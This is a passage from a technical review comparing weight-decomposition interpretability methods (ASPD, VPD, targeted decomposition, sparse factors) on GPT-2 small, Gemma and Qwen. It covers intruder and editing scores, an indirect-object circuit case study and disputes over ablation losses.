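| Intruder, GPT-2 small | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| Intruder, Gemma | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Intruder, Qwen | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.02 |
| Overlap, GPT-2 small | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
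| Overlap, Gemma | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.14 ± 0.00 |
| Overlap, Qwen | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.00 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| Matching, GPT-2 small | 1.02 ± 0.14 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.13 |
| Matching, Gemma | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | −0.02 ± 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.12 |
| Matching, Qwen | 0.61 ± 0.14 | 0.64 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.10 ± 0.14 |

ASPD clearly beats VPD on the intruder test in the two larger models. But the test uses only when a component is on, which in ASPD depends entirely on the component's SAE-like feature, so ASPD could score high even if $u_c$ and $v_c$ were meaningless. The matching score is better evidence about the weights because it depends on what a component writes, and on that score ASPD and the transcoder are about equal in all three models. Tying components to residual-stream features therefore seems to help mainly with when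 they switch on, especially in Gemma.

VPD's two bad results on Gemma probably stem from one problem. If its components activate on nearly the same tokens, the texts that activate different components look alike, and nobody could identify the intruder.

For the editing test, the researchers chose a target feature in the separate SAE, found the components with the largest estimated effect on it, and subtracted them from the original matrix. They measured the target's share of the total change in feature activations, then divided it by the share they got from subtracting the same number of randomly chosen components. A ratio of 1 means the selected components did no better than random ones. They repeated the test with sets of up to 50 target features.

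| Measure and model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One target** | | | | |
| Ratio, GPT-2 small | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| Ratio, Gemma | 2.7 ± 0.8 | 4.3 ± 1.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Ratio, Qwen | 6.7 ± 0.9 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Share, GPT-2 small | 0.040 ± 0.005 | 0.049 ± 0.010 | 0.017 ± 0.002 | 0.007 ± 0.004 |
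| Share, Gemma | 0.013 ± 0.004 | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
| Share, Qwen | 0.053 ± 0.006 | 0.050 ± 0.005 | 0.020 ± 0.003 | 0.021 ± 0.003 |
| **Sets of targets** | | | | |
| Ratio, GPT-2 small | 2.8 ± 0.2 | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Ratio, Gemma | 1.8 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.0 |
| Ratio, Qwen | 11.1 ± 0.6 | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.0 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Share, GPT-2 small | 0.022 ± 0.001 | 0.027 ± 0.003 | 0.015 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.001 |
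| Share, Gemma | 0.008 ± 0.001 | 0.008 ± 0.001 | 0.004 ± 0.000 | 0.004 ± 0.000 |
| Share, Qwen | 0.044 ± 0.002 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 0.017 ± 0.001 | 0.015 ± 0.001 |

The ratios make the edits look more precise than they are. In Qwen, about 5% of the change from ASPD's single-target edits falls on the target. The transcoder's share is almost the same, and its ratio is lower mostly because its random edits hit the target more often. ASPD's share is about 2.7 times higher than VPD's, not seven times higher as the ratios imply.

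The test also measures changes only on tokens where a target feature is active. ASPD trains a component only on tokens where it is on, but subtracting the component changes the matrix for every token. If $v_c$ includes an extra direction that never occurs on the tokens where component $c$ is on, that direction does no harm in training. After the edit, the matrix will write $-u_c$ wherever that direction occurs, and the score won't reflect this change.

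### How fair the VPD baseline is

Cao and colleagues gave VPD the same training data and number of components as ASPD, and tried several changes that might improve its results. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 small from 0.37 to 0.53. The scores on Gemma and Qwen stayed near chance, at 0.22 and 0.26. Adding automatic adjustment of the sparsity loss didn't help either.

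With both the local loss and the 0.1 threshold, however, VPD scored 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. Both scores are well below ASPD's but well above chance, and the Gemma score is higher than the transcoder's 0.29. The researchers' conclusion that VPD still fails to produce interpretable components on these models is therefore too strong for this version.

Other choices put VPD at a disadvantage. Its loss weights were the same for all three models, although VPD is known to be sensitive to them. ASPD and the transcoder could set the number of active components directly, and both had an extra loss to revive dead components. VPD was also designed to decompose all of a model's matrices together. When it decomposes only one matrix in a deep model, the rest of the network may hide much of the effect of an ablation, leaving little training signal.

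Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* when they ran VPD on the second MLP matrix of layer 8 in GPT-2 small. With its usual output loss, VPD improved slowly, then levelled off before it was accurate enough to compare with the other methods. They replaced that loss with a local one for their circuit experiments. Together, the two papers show that VPD's published recipe doesn't transfer easily to single matrices of larger models, but not how well it would do after careful tuning or on all the matrices at once.

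### Weight components for the indirect-object task

For their largest case study, Cao and colleagues trained ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components in each. They looked for the components involved in processing the familiar prompt in which John gives a drink to Mary. They didn't train on circuit labels, but they used Wang and colleagues' list of heads and positions to decide where to look, so they didn't rediscover the circuit independently.

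They scored a query component $q$ at position $i$ and a key component $k$ at position $j$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\bigl|(v_q \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)\,(u_q^h \cdot u_k^h)\bigr|,$$

where $u^h$ is the part of a write direction that belongs to head $h$. This is the product of three numbers that VPD's authors use, without the rotation, because GPT-2 doesn't use RoPE. Taking the absolute value also means that a pair that lowers attention scores as highly as one that raises it. To test the best pairs, the researchers subtracted them from the query and key matrices and recalculated the head's attention.

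| Head and type | Query component | Key component | Attention that fell after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate token | "John" | "John" | Second "John" to first |
| 4.11, previous token | Token after a name | Names | "went" to first "John" |
| 5.5, induction | Names | Token after a name | Second "John" to "went" |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | Prepositions | Names, more strongly when repeated | "to" to second "John" |
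| 9.6, name mover | Prepositions; contexts around a name | Names | "to" to "Mary" |
| 11.10, negative name mover | Prepositions and verbs | Names | "to" to "Mary" |

For head 4.11, the researchers also removed two query and two key components that are active much more generally. This weakened attention to the previous token at many positions, while the edit in the table had its largest effect at "went". The head seems to combine a general preference for the previous token with a specific response to names.

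Links from value to output components depend on the same kind of overlap, multiplied by the attention weight:

$$A^h_{ij}\,(v_V \cdot x_j)\,(u_V^h \cdot v_O^h)$$

The score for a link between components in different layers uses the earlier component's contribution and its overlap with the later component's read direction, and ignores the normalisation between the layers. By these scores, a duplicate-name component from head 3.0 and an induction component from head 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to the value components of head 8.6. Head 8.6 then feeds the queries of heads 9.6 and 11.10.

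The researchers edited weights to test the query-key pairs but not the other links, and they measured the effect on the head's own attention pattern, not on the model's answer. Evidence for the other links comes from the scores, gradient estimates and probes. For example, the researchers repeated sequences of 60 random tokens to check that the suspected induction component responds to repetition. This supports the component's label but doesn't show that head 8.6 uses its output. The new links are more fine-grained but less well supported than the connections between whole heads that Wang and colleagues had tested with path patching.

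Some of the explanations are also too general. In the induction head, the key component responds to any token after a name. In this prompt, those tokens include "and" after "Mary" as well as "went" after "John", so the component pair doesn't explain why the second "John" attends to "went". In name mover 9.6, the most important value component responds to women, promotes female names and suppresses male ones, which can distinguish Mary from John but not from Alice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no component specific to Mary and studied only this prompt.

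In ASPD, the query, key and value matrices of a layer share one set of switches, which automatically groups components across the matrices. For example, component 101 in the key matrix of layer 8 is on for the same tokens as component 101 in the value matrix. VPD has to group its subcomponents after training, and researchers are still comparing ways to do it. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner expected a method based on output gradients to recover known groups better than one based on causal importances that rise and fall together, but it did worse.

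### The dispute over ablation losses

The VPD paper says that the parts of a decomposition should add up to the weights, and that any combination of the unimportant parts should be removable. Cao and colleagues left both requirements out of ASPD after testing the corresponding losses on other methods. The table gives each model's intruder score, then its single-target editing ratio.

| Version | GPT-2 small | Gemma | Qwen |
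|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54; 3.0 | 0.29; 4.3 | 0.60; 2.5 |
| With a loss for matching the weights | 0.45; 1.6 | 0.24; 2.2 | 0.36; 2.6 |
| With a loss for random ablations | 0.18; 0.6 | 0.24; 2.6 | 0.22; 1.0 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43; 0.3 | 0.25; 0.7 | 0.24; 1.1 |
| Without the loss for matching the weights | 0.42; 0.3 | 0.24; 0.0 | 0.28; 1.1 |
| Without the ablation losses | 0.28; 0.1 | 0.30; 0.4 | 0.27; 0.4 |

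The ablation losses mostly hurt the transcoder, but removing them from VPD made single-target editing worse on all three models. The researchers added the two losses to the transcoder separately, although VPD uses them together, and couldn't add adversarial ablation without changing the transcoder's design. They never tested any of these losses on ASPD itself. They still think ablation losses may be useful because the losses should produce parts that people can edit independently, but they aren't sure such parts exist in practice.

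A deeper disagreement is about what the scores should measure. VPD's developers consider an interpretable component a failure if it isn't part of the model's computation, so a drop in the intruder score could be acceptable to them. On their small model only, they measured how well a decomposition predicts text under random and adversarial masks, and found that it does worse when trained without the adversary. Cao and colleagues measured whether components in larger models have recognisable meanings and localised effects, but not how ASPD's reconstruction changes the model's output or whether it survives adversarial ablation. Neither group has applied both kinds of test to both methods on the same model.

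Local and output-level training involve a similar trade-off. A local loss penalizes all errors in a matrix's output equally, even those in directions that later layers ignore. An output loss penalizes only errors that affect the prediction, but its signal is weaker in a deep model. Adding the local loss to VPD modestly improved the intruder score but lowered the editing ratio on GPT-2 small from 0.9 to 0.3 and increased overlap on Qwen. Local training by itself therefore doesn't account for ASPD's advantage.

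### Decomposing only what selected inputs use

Vigouroux and Sharkey kept the ablation losses but reduced the computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that process chosen inputs, such as one programming language. They call this method targeted parameter decomposition. Running VPD on those inputs alone would leave its subcomponents unconstrained in directions that the inputs never use, so they train on two streams of text. On the target texts, the subcomponents must reproduce the output by themselves while an adversary masks the rest of each matrix. On ordinary text, the rest of each matrix stays at full strength, and the loss penalises the subcomponents for being important.

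One decomposition of VPD's original four-layer model targeted CSS, a language for styling web pages. It used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language tested.

They then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings and targeted just two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which normally continue with "np" and "pd". They swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents in layer 9. One pair was in an MLP, and the other, in the value matrix, carries information from the library's name to the last token. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions elsewhere barely changed. These were the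 only two pairs they tried. Training never optimised for such a swap, so this is stronger evidence about the weights than removing a component would be. However, it is an easy case because the two phrases are short and memorised.

Attention was the least stable part. When Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the two-line decomposition of the four-layer model from a different random start, the read directions agreed closely, but the write directions in the query and key matrices agreed less. They suspect that queries and keys can drift together during training, so they still match each other but use slightly different directions from the original model. Adversarial masks should prevent this by mixing original and decomposed matrices, but apparently don't do so completely.

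They also tested for backup mechanisms that a minimal explanation may omit. If a subcomponent has a hidden backup, removing it should do little damage in the full model but much more when only the identified circuit is running. The test worked on a toy model trained to copy a number in two separate attention layers, revealing that the decomposition had missed many redundant subcomponents. They found no such problem for the two Python lines, but some signs of one for CSS. The test is informative for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so passing it doesn't establish that an explanation is complete.

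### Splitting a matrix into sparse factors

Yan and colleagues proposed sparse weight decomposition, which approximates a weight matrix by the product of two others, $W \approx AB$, in which most entries are 0. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one piece that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. The method chooses the factors to minimise the error on a small sample of activations, or on the weights alone when no sample is available, and doesn't learn when each piece matters.

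On GPT-2 small, the method needed only a few thousand tokens to reach a low error, compared with about a million for the trained methods. The largest test replaced one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. On several standard tasks, the method's circuits had fewer connections than those from transcoders or VPD at the same accuracy. But a connection here is a nonzero entry in a read or write direction, and sparse factors have fewer of these by design, so the comparison favours the method.

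Sparse directions may also not be natural units for attention, because attention has no equivalent of neurons to give single coordinates a meaning. The best evidence that the method can still be useful for attention is one selected example from GPT-2 small. Removing a single query piece in head 9.3 sent most of the head's attention to the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.775.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices, errors accumulated and the cross-entropy was 3.90. They lowered it to 3.44 by training the nonzero entries to predict text, but the new weights no longer have to match the original ones, so the trained model's circuits may not be circuits of GPT-2.

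The four methods have reached different sizes partly because they demand different things.

| Method | Largest whole model | Largest partial test | Must the parts match the weights? | Adversarial masks in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, by its authors | 67 million parameters | – | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted decomposition | – | 12-layer model, two lines of code | Yes, including the undecomposed rest | Yes |
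| ASPD | GPT-2 small | Qwen-3-8B, one matrix | No | No |
| Sparse factors | GPT-2 small, with retraining | Qwen3.5-27B, one matrix | Approximately, before retraining | No |

Tests on models with billions of parameters have all split one matrix at a time, so none has yet produced a complete attention circuit. Such a circuit needs at least the query, key, value and output matrices of one layer, and the bracket-closing circuit needed several layers.
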